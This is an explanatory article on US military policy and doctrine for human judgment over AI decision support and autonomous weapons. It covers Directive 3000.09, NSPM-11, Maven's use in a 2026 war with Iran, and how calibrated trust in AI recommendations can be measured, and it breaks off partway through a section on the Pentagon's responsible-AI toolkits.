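# Military doctrine and guidance on human judgment in AI-assisted decisions

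## What are human judgment, decision support and doctrine?

Military guidance on human judgment in AI-assisted decisions consists of the laws, policies, manuals and training texts that set out what people must do when software advises them. Military staffs now use such software to rank possible targets, draft plans and summarise intelligence reports. The texts generally leave the final choice to a person, whose role they describe with a broad word such as judgment, oversight or control. In ordinary use, judgment means weighing evidence and consequences where no rule settles the answer. Military doctrine, the officially endorsed principles for how a force operates, already depends on judgment because it guides commanders while leaving them room to depart from its principles. The difficulty with AI is that a person can keep the formal power to decide while the software does most of the weighing.

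### Advising and engaging

AI decision support is software that advises people, whereas an autonomous weapon system applies force itself. The main US policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), defines one as a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters by itself from the early 1990s, arguably met that definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). A semi-autonomous weapon may track targets and steer itself to them, but it attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen.

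Autonomous weapons and advisory tools differ in when a person can exercise judgment. The operator of an autonomous weapon judges before activation whether to launch it, in what area, for how long and against what kind of target. After that, the weapon finds its own targets. An advisory tool's output has no effect until a person acts on it, and that person can question, change or ignore it. The human role is therefore larger in principle with an advisory tool, but how large it is in practice depends on how much of the tool's work the person checks.

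Analysts disagree about where to draw the line between decision support and autonomous weapons. Just Security finds it unclear how the Pentagon's categories apply to AI agents that propose plans to commanders. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and directs weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon system, because the official definition depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The proposal keeps the test of "without further intervention", so software whose suggestions wait for a person's order would still count as advice. But the paper also describes the category more loosely, as any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and that would cover far more systems.

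### Decision support in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States used decision support on a large scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box. When a user selects one, the system proposes aircraft or other assets to strike it and ranks them by time, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike from the same screen. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. The total passed 13,000 in 38 days, according to a White House count reported in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

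Maven also included Anthropic's Claude, a large language model (a program that generates text from patterns it has learned). Accounts of Claude's role differ. Klare describes a combined system that lets commanders generate target lists and rank them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps users work Maven's other modules and does not itself recommend targets.

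Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools turned hours or days of work into seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Before that final decision, in the process Defense One outlines, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, a specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders. Some of this work can be done before a war, so 1,000 strikes in a day does not necessarily mean 1,000 hurried reviews. But whoever gives the final approval relies on this earlier work.

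On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 100 children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The building had once belonged to a military base next door, and American target data still reflected the old use. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen in systems that did not exchange data. Klare calls the role of AI in the strike unclear, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. By early July the Pentagon had released no findings. On the facts known so far, the error was in the target data well before the strike was approved, and an approving officer could have caught it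 only by checking the entry against newer evidence.

### Forty-five minutes and three plans

A planning case shows the points of judgment more clearly, because one small group does all the work. Suppose a US Army brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, has orders to stop an enemy force advancing up a valley. Army practice gives a headquarters one-third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to the units below it. The brigade staff has 45 minutes of its third left. A language model has drafted three courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff prepares for the commander to compare and choose from.

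In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT, software that planners use to generate and compare courses of action, to its largest experimental exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI in much of its planning during an April 2026 rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, but its officers wrote their courses of action by hand. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, explained in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Better models could solve that problem, but they would not remove the objection of principle raised by three captains from the brigade. The captains wrote for the Modern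 War Institute at West Point that accepting risk and choosing the decisive operation are the job an officer is commissioned to do.

In the imagined brigade, judgment could enter first with the question put to the tool, when somebody decided what to tell the model about the enemy, the ground and the commander's purpose. If that person pasted in the order from division and requested three options, the model may have returned three versions of one idea and left out a better fourth plan. In the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, Captain Regina Ebell, who helped build an AI agent for a wargame at the Army's staff college, says she learned that "you don't just ask one question and accept the first answer". The brigade's question had already been asked when the 45 minutes began, so a staff that now notices a gap in it has to start again with less time.

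The staff then checks the facts. The captains' Modern War Institute article lists errors their section chiefs caught in AI output: wrong unit designations, reversed phase lines (map lines that mark the stages of a movement), invented control measures that sounded real, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. These errors appeared in clean, correct military prose, a problem the captains call "hidden confidence". If one of the three plans needs the reserve to reach a bridge in 50 minutes and the true time is 90, an officer would have to measure the route to find the error, because the paragraph would still make sense. If the staff keeps 15 minutes for comparing the plans and deciding, it has ten minutes to check each one, which is enough to test the few facts the plan depends on but not every fact in it. Choosing which facts to test is itself a judgment, perhaps the most skilled one the staff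 makes.

The comparison of plans is harder to observe. The model may supply its own table of strengths and weaknesses and recommend one plan. A staff that has already decided what matters most, such as keeping a reserve rather than holding the forward ridge, can judge the plans against its own priorities. If it starts from the model's ranking instead, it is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. Software need not encourage this bias. The executive officer of the real brigade had an AI tool produce awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early, and brought them to the staff's meeting.

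Last, the commander picks a plan, alters one or rejects all three, and accepts the risk. This is the step where a commander can most easily give approval without using judgment. With two minutes left, a commander who approves the top-ranked plan unread issues the same order as one who has found its weak point and accepted it. Both satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action before it happens. The outcome doesn't show which commander used judgment either. Calibrated reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and a commander who approves a good plan unread has accepted good advice only by luck.

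### The ladder of documents

The staff's duties at each of these points depend on written rules from several levels of authority. A lower-level text may add detail to a higher-level one but may not contradict it. The American hierarchy is roughly as follows.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The whole executive branch |
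| Presidential memorandum | The president | The departments and agencies that it addresses |
| Directive or instruction | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense for a directive; usually a senior Pentagon official for an instruction | The Department of Defense, including every service |
| Strategy | The leaders of the department or of a service | Offices to which it assigns tasks; others only if an order or directive makes it binding |
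| Doctrine publication | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for joint forces; each service for its own | Commanders and staffs, who follow it unless their judgment of the situation tells against it |
| Service memorandum | A service's secretary, chief or senior official | Members of that service, or the part of it that the memorandum addresses |
| Training publication | A service's training organisations | Units and schools, which train and assess people by it |

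Congress can order the Pentagon to write new rules. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence authorization bill for 2027 would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

At the next level down, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. It is an instruction to officials and creates no rights enforceable in court. A captain on a brigade staff is unlikely to work from it, but it affects the staff through the documents that others must revise because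 of it.

Whom a text binds can matter as much as its wording. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that Directive 3000.09 applies to the Department of Defense and not to the Central Intelligence Agency. The presidential memorandum, however, addresses the CIA's director by title. An Army officer and a CIA officer who look at the same AI-ranked list may therefore work under different rules. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so its requirement that the services write doctrine and training does not cover the brigade's planning software.

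Strategies fit awkwardly on the ladder because they consist mostly of aims. They gain force when a stronger document refers to them, as when the Department of Defense required AI in weapons to conform to its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Doctrine works by shaping habits. Army Doctrine Publication 5-0, the Army's general text on planning and operations, assigns commanders to drive planning and staffs to support it, and the captains at Fort Polk used that division of labour to set their own limit on AI.

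The lowest two texts in this hierarchy are the closest to the imagined brigade. A captain can learn from a service memorandum which tools may handle which information. A training publication can set out a task, the conditions in which a soldier performs it, and the standard the soldier must meet. However, a phrase such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" can be repeated unchanged at every level, with each text citing the one above, which leaves the trainer to decide what it means.

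### Four questions for any text

Four questions test whether a text is concrete enough for that trainer, and for a tester who comes afterwards.

1. Does it name an act that an observer could see? Nobody can watch an officer "exercise judgment", but an evaluator can watch one measure a route on the map and correct the model's travel time.
2. Does it give the conditions? A check that a staff completes in an afternoon may collapse in 45 minutes, at night, or with the network down.
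3. Does it give a pass mark? Without one, a staff that catches one false travel time in five has "reviewed the output" just as surely as a staff that catches all five.
4. Does it say who checks, and what follows a failure? The answer may be a repeated exercise, the loss of permission to use the tool, or a report to higher headquarters.

A high-level text such as a directive may reasonably fail all four tests, since it has to cover missile crews, drone pilots and headquarters alike. This becomes a problem when no lower-level text passes them.

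The captains' proposals in the Modern War Institute article would bar AI from writing the commander's intent (the short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state) or any product that needs a commander's approval, unless a person explicitly validates it. Each brigade would write these limits into its standing procedures before they are tested in operations, and name a validator for each class of product. The proposals therefore establish who must check and when, but not how thoroughly, since "validate" could mean measuring every route or reading the page once. They also set no pass mark and no consequences for a staff whose validator lets an invented phase line through.

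## What does Directive 3000.09 require, and does it cover advice?

The official source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is one sentence in Directive 3000.09. In the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise such judgment "over the use of force". This requirement applies to the weapon's design, so a launcher that gives its crew a fair chance to judge each shot meets it even if the crew then fires without thinking. A separate clause requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire).

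A commander's decision hours before launch can count as the human judgment the directive requires, because officials who review a new weapon look for room for judgment in "the envisioned planning and employment processes".

The directive's glossary defines 17 terms, some as narrow as "state transition matrix", but not "judgment" or "appropriate". The omission is deliberate. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. Just Security's own interpretation is that the level depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. A designer can use these factors as a checklist, but they don't specify how much less judgment is acceptable when the crew has ten seconds instead of ten minutes.

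### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who or what selects the target, and it defines selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. An operator selects the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, while an autonomous weapon selects its own once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but a person can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

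A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. An officer who fires a missile at a particular tank column has selected a target, but one who sends it to hunt any tank in a valley has left the selection to the missile. Just Security describes a case between these two, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may then search for the tanks one by one, and it gives no time limit or distance after which the operator's selection expires.

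The category also depends on how a force intends to use the weapon. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. A change of procedure could turn such a drone from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one with no change to the hardware. To guard against this, the directive forbids commanders without specific approval from using or modifying a weapon in a way that would require senior review.

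### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

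- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects as targets, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects.

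The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. An exempt weapon skips only the senior review. Its design must still allow appropriate human judgment, and it must still be tested.

The officials check seven points at each review, and the point on human judgment is stricter at the second. Before development, the design must include "the necessary capabilities" for people to exercise judgment. Before fielding, the weapon's capabilities, interface, doctrine, procedures and training must "have been demonstrated" to allow it. The fielding requirement is the closest the directive comes to a test of the human role, but the directive does not specify who takes part in the demonstration, what they must do, or what result would count against the weapon.

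The public has no past cases from which to learn what the directive's standard for human judgment means in practice, as it does for "reasonable" in the courts. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, reported that no Pentagon organisation had tried to take a weapon through the review. Nine months after the revision, DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the policy. If reviewers have since decided that a weapon leaves enough room for human judgment, a trainer outside that programme cannot find out what persuaded them.

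### What a trainer or tester can use

Other clauses are more concrete. The table sets five of them beside an exercise or trial that could follow from each.

| Requirement in the directive | What a trainer or tester could do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The interface is readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions fall to them and which to the system | Stop a trial midway and ask operators what the system will do next | How many operators must answer correctly |
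| Operators have clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Time an operator who has to switch a function off during a simulated attack | How fast is fast enough |
| The weapon finishes an attack within the time and area its users intended; otherwise it stops or asks for input | Move the target out of the area and record what the weapon does | How precisely users must state their intentions |
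| The services certify that operators' training prepares them to exercise appropriate judgment | Compare the certificate with the lessons behind it | Which skills the certificate must cover |
| Training and doctrine teach the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Add decoys or jamming and ask trainees to predict how the system will fail | Which failures they must foresee |

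These clauses best answer the question about conditions, one of the four set out earlier. The directive requires realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, and new tests when the software changes. It answers the question of who checks reasonably well, since it gives named offices testing duties and makes the services certify their operators. It is uneven on observable acts. An evaluator can watch someone switch off a function, but the clause on certification repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it.

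The directive sets no performance thresholds itself and leaves most of that work to others. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of the autonomy, but it explicitly assigns no office to set a threshold for human performance. The nearest duty is to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, one of which calls for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

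The directive's definition of failure offers a way around part of this gap because it includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements (attacks on people or things that nobody meant to target) to "acceptable levels". Suppose an operator supervises a gun that defends an airfield against drones and picks its own targets. A tester could fly a friendly drone into the gun's sector ten times and count how often the operator stops the gun in time. Each missed stop would be a failure under the directive, even though the machine worked as designed. The directive does not set an acceptable rate, so someone else would have to decide whether seven stops in ten is enough.

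### From 2012 to 2023

The directive's only major revision so far, in 2023, left its core "unchanged", as Garamone (2023) put it in the Pentagon's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. In the 2012 text, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, an autonomous weapon could attack "without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 text has only "an operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

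The revision mainly added procedure. It incorporated the AI ethical principles the Pentagon had adopted in 2020 and created a working group to support the senior reviewers. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the chairman in the review. Lawfare points out that the new text, unlike the old one, separates AI from autonomy. The distinction is useful because a weapon can select targets by simple rules without any AI, and AI can be used only to advise a person.

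Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office at the time, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements," according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). He said the update came when it did because the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that it was also meant to create a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision made no radical change and objected for that reason, calling the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons. Neither Horowitz nor Human Rights Watch claimed that the revision had made the human role more specific.

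### Does it require a human in the loop?

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase appears nowhere in it. Such a rule would contradict the rest of the text, which defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further intervention and lays out how to get one approved. A supervised gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles can fire without anyone approving each shot, and it does not need the senior review.

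The common understanding that Horowitz wanted still did not exist in June 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The official may have been describing current practice, since operators choose the targets of semi-autonomous weapons and Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack. But the directive permits such a weapon with three signatures before development and three before fielding, so the practice can change without any change to the directive.

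The directive only determines which weapons need the extra review, and neither bans nor authorises any particular kind. The belief that it bans certain kinds is an older, related mistake, which Lawfare describes as widespread both inside and outside the Defense Department.

A trainer who mistakenly believes the directive requires human approval of every shot would teach the wrong thing, drilling operators on when to approve and when to refuse. Under the actual text, the operator of an autonomous weapon may make the last real decision before switching it on, so the training has to cover what that operator should know by then about the area, the civilians likely to be there and the errors the weapon tends to make. The same mistake can make new legislation look unnecessary. Horowitz, now out of government, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of the human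 into law, which would have little point if the directive already guaranteed that role.

### Advice inside and outside a weapon

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems," which leaves out planning software such as the brigade's. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover an unarmed surveillance drone that finds targets for others to strike.

The directive covers advice when the software that gives it is part of a weapon. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out potential targets to the operator or prioritize selected targets, as long as the operator decides which to attack. For example, software that ranks ten vehicles on a missile launcher's console must pass realistic tests and have a display that trained operators can understand, and the service must certify those operators. The directive imposes none of these duties on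 software that ranks the same vehicles on a headquarters server and sends the list to a targeting officer, although that officer may have more influence over what American forces strike that day.

The directive's scope depends on the term "weapon system", for which it refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. A platform such as Maven is hard to classify because a user can receive a proposed target and order the strike on one screen. CSIS observes that people still read the directive as applying to the drone or munition that delivers the force. On that reading, the directive does not cover Maven, and extending it to do so would require a change of wording or an official interpretation.

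Widening the directive's scope to cover advice would not be enough by itself, because the directive is mainly concerned with unintended engagements, which are attacks on something that commanders and operators did not mean to target. Bad advice can lead them to choose the wrong target. In the strike on the school in Minab, the attackers apparently intended to hit that building but were mistaken about what it was. The role of AI there remains unclear, but an advisory tool that passed on an outdated entry would produce the same kind of error. The weapon would work properly and hit the selected target, so a tester who counted only weapons that strayed from their targets would record a success. The definition of an unintended engagement does include collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows, so an investigator might still classify such a strike as unintended. But a text written for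 advisory tools would have to address the mistaken choice of target directly.

The AI ethical principles provide a weaker link to advice. The directive applies them to AI in weapons, but they cover the department's AI capabilities in general, including advisory ones. The principles therefore require the user of a planning tool to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but the directive's rules on interfaces, testing and certification do not apply.

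### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that set the 90-day deadline for the update and the yearly reviews after it. The update should lead the department to adopt AI deliberately, in systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". NSPM-11 also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden administration memorandum on AI, and its associated guidance. According to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, the rescinded memorandum's full title ended with the aim of fostering AI's "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". NSPM-11 has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

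NSPM-11 does not contain the phrase "human judgment". Its nearest equivalents, controllability and steerability, are properties of the machine. Controllability is the ability to observe a system's operation and results, and to "take corrective action as needed". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. An engineer could test both more easily than judgment, because a monitor either can detect and correct a fault or can't. But a person can monitor outcomes and correct them afterwards without having weighed the decision that produced them. If controllability replaced judgment in the new directive, a targeting tool could meet the standard even if staff did not find and fix its errors until the next day.

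The memorandum's stress on the chain of command seems to respond mainly to a dispute over the role of companies. It defines the chain as the designated succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", and it tells agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can disable, or secretly alter, an AI system that forces depend on. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum establishes that officers, not suppliers, decide how to use a lawful tool, but it does not specify how much an officer must understand about the tool's advice before acting on it.

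CSIS sees the memorandum as a reason to widen the directive. NSPM-11 describes AI as a stack of layers, from chips to applications, and requires that all AI the agencies adopt be controllable, so a directive limited to munitions would not cover the layer that increasingly picks the targets. The memorandum also orders a separate policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, due within the same 90 days, and tells agencies to bring their other guidance into line. The Pentagon could instead regulate advisory tools through those texts and leave Directive 3000.09 to weapons.

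Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the timetable a week after the signing. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) argued that the short deadline and the stated wish to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" raised doubts about whether anyone had analysed the risks. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States could then lose bases or overflight rights in allied countries, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident. He asked for answers by 26 June on six points. Two of them explicitly mention AI decision support: how the update would prevent friendly fire that results from a tool's targeting recommendations, and what staff the Pentagon had assigned to limit civilian harm from such tools. The 2023 text does not cover these systems.

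The fears in Gallego's letter rest more on the memorandum's deadline and tone than on its requirements, which include "rigorous" testing and evaluation. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the possible changes, because the existing directive was adaptable and the military would want reliable weapons. But commanders have more reason of their own to protect reliability than any other part of the directive. They have less immediate reason to defend the time and training that judgment takes, since these slow an operation down. Gallego's letter also asked about any change that would curtail "human judgement over the use of force". Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to the senator the following week.

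The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. News and web searches on 6 December 2026 found no report that the Pentagon had published the update. It may have issued the update without announcing it, or it may be late. The memorandum called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public. The latest public version found dates from January 2023, and it does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" or cover advisory software.

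## What do "justified confidence" and "appropriate trust" ask of a user?

Unlike Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's documents on responsible AI apply to advisory software such as the imagined brigade's planning tool, and much of their guidance for users concerns trust. "Justified confidence" is the Pentagon's phrase for trust based on evidence of how a system performs in its intended use. "Appropriate trust" comes from research on automation and means trust that matches what the system can do. Under both standards, a user must rely on a tool neither too much nor too little. An evaluator can measure this reliance, but the Pentagon's toolkits for applying its principles leave project teams to decide whether and how to measure it.

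### From judgment to confidence

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, on the recommendation of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. The principles cover both combat and non-combat functions, according to *A Closer Look*, an announcement by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which then led the department's work on AI.

Two of the Department of Defense's five AI principles describe people. Under the "responsible" principle, personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. This covers both the engineer who trains a model and the captain who reads its output, so it cannot be specific about the work of either. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how to operate it. The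 other three, "equitable", "reliable" and "governable", mostly concern what builders must do, such as reduce unintended bias, test a system within defined uses and make it possible to switch off.

The vocabulary changed with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed in June 2022. One of its six headings is "warfighter trust", whose goal is for system operators to reach "a standard level of technological familiarity and proficiency" and so gain justified confidence in AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, had already given "justified confidence" a chapter in its 2021 final report.

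In 2020, users were expected to exercise judgment, take care and understand the system. The 2022 strategy calls for familiarity, proficiency and confidence. "Proficiency" is more useful to a trainer than "judgment" because it suggests a skill that can be tested, and "a standard level" suggests a pass mark. But the strategy left others to set that level, and an operator can be proficient in the wrong thing. An officer who is skilled enough to get three courses of action out of a language model in four minutes may still miss a false travel time in all three.

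*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the principles advanced the department's thinking but are "not sufficient" to guide everything from development to operations. Like the 2022 strategy, it describes setting standard terms and definitions as a foundational task. Definitions would help a trainer and a tester mean the same thing by "confidence", but the two would still have to agree on how much evidence is enough to justify it.

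### Trust and reliance

John Lee and Katrina See gave the standard account of the underlying idea in *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems. The review defines trust as an attitude, a person's belief that something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation without checking it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A captain who distrusts a planning tool may still copy its travel times because the briefing starts in five minutes, and one who trusts it may still measure the route because the brigade's procedures require it.

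A user's trust and reliance may not match what the system can do. Lee and See describe three aspects of the match between trust and capability. Calibration is whether the overall level of trust fits the system's overall capability. Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in capability, so a user with poor resolution trusts a tool about as much when it is usually wrong as when it is usually right. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the tool as a whole. The officers of the 3rd Mobile Brigade showed specific trust when they kept AI out of one planning task, writing courses of action. That was not under-reliance if the tools were as poor at the task as the officers' commander believed.

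A captain's trust may match the tool's reliability by luck, as when someone who trusts every computer happens to receive a good one. For that trust to be justified, the captain also needs evidence, such as the tool's error rate on routes through similar country. Whoever holds the test results therefore has a duty to share them, because users cannot base their confidence on figures that the programme office does not release.

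The Pentagon has often written about trust as something to increase. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* opens by quoting then-Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin: "AI systems only work when they are based in trust". CDAO's overview says that responsible AI "enables warfighter trust" and so brings more capability to the battlefield. Increasing trust makes sense if the main problem is that soldiers refuse good tools, but on Lee and See's account, raising trust in a tool that deserves less of it makes decisions worse.

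### Two officers and a hundred recommendations

Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations about possible targets, and 80 of them are right. The trainers know which 80, because they wrote the exercise. Officers A and B each accept or reject every recommendation.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 14 | 4 |
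| Correct decisions, of 100 | 82 | 86 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong advice accepted) | 70% | 20% |
| Under-reliance (share of right advice rejected) | 5% | 12.5% |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 74% |

A decision is correct if the officer accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Officer A makes 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions and officer B makes 70 + 16 = 86. Accepting everything unread would give 80, so A's review adds only two correct decisions and B's adds six. The officers differ more in the targets they send forward for attack. About one in six of A's is wrong, compared with one in 18 or 19 of B's.

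The acceptance rate does not show this difference. Judging by that rate alone, a manager might think A was willing to use the tool and B was reluctant. Choosing the officer whose acceptance rate is closest to the tool's 80% accuracy would not help either. An officer who accepted 74 recommendations at random would, on average, accept about 59 right ones and 15 wrong ones, and decide correctly about 64 times. That is about 22 fewer correct decisions than B made with the same acceptance rate.

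A trust survey has a similar weakness. All three officers could correctly answer that they expect the tool to be right about 80% of the time. Their trust in the tool as a whole would be well calibrated, but the survey would not show whether they could tell which 20 recommendations to refuse.

Which officer does better also depends on how accurate the tool is. Suppose a new version is right 90 times in 100 and the officers' rates of over-reliance and under-reliance stay the same. On average, A would then be correct 88.5 times and B 86.75 times, while accepting every output unread would beat both with 90. The officers do equally well when the tool is right about 87% of the time. Above that point, B's caution loses more correct decisions than it gains, if every error counts the same.

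In targeting, accepting a wrong target and refusing a right one are seldom equally harmful. With the better tool, A would accept seven wrong targets and refuse 4.5 right ones, while B would accept two and refuse 11.25. B's habits are preferable if accepting a wrong target is more than 1.35 times as harmful as refusing a right one. Few commanders would doubt that it is if the wrong target might be a school, but many would set the ratio lower for a tool that suggests which reports to read first. The appropriate level of reliance therefore depends on more than the tool's accuracy. Someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and a commander can do that before the exercise and write it down.

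These measurements need cases with known answers. In operations, a staff rarely learns whether a target it refused was genuine, so an evaluator would have to plant errors in an exercise or trial, as human-factors specialists do. The test must also include enough errors. If a tool is right 95% of the time, an officer who reviews 100 of its recommendations sees only five errors, and one lucky catch changes that officer's over-reliance rate by 20 percentage points.

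### What the toolkits ask, and of whom

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, made an early attempt to turn the 2020 principles into a working procedure. It began in March 2020 and published its guidelines in November 2021, according to its *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*. The guidelines are for people who help develop AI, such as programme managers, commercial vendors and government partners. The team answers worksheet questions during planning, development and deployment. In the planning phase, it defines the task, chooses quantitative measures of the system's performance and identifies the end users.

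The Responsible AI Toolkit built on those guidelines. CDAO released it on 14 November 2023 as a key product of the 2022 strategy (CDAO launch notice, *Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023). Its main part is the SHIELD assessment, whose letters stand for six activities, from "set foundations" to "detect via continuous monitoring". Teams write "statements of concern", short factual descriptions of a risk, and then plan how to reduce each risk. The process is voluntary, and teams can filter the questions to suit their project.

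A matrix shows who is responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted or informed for each question, so a programme manager does not have to know everything about the system. CDAO's landing page for the toolkit lists end users among those who can take part, along with programme managers, developers, acquisition teams and lawyers. An operator may therefore help to answer the questions, but the assessment is of the project. The questions most relevant to the user's performance come in three of its stages.

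In the assessment stage, CDAO asks whether a project has suitable ways to assess its "trustworthiness, and confidence measures" and "benchmarks of success and failure" for them. This comes close to a pass mark for users, because a team that chose over-reliance as its measure of confidence would have to say what rate of it counts as failure. But the team could instead choose a survey of users' trust and set a benchmark for that.

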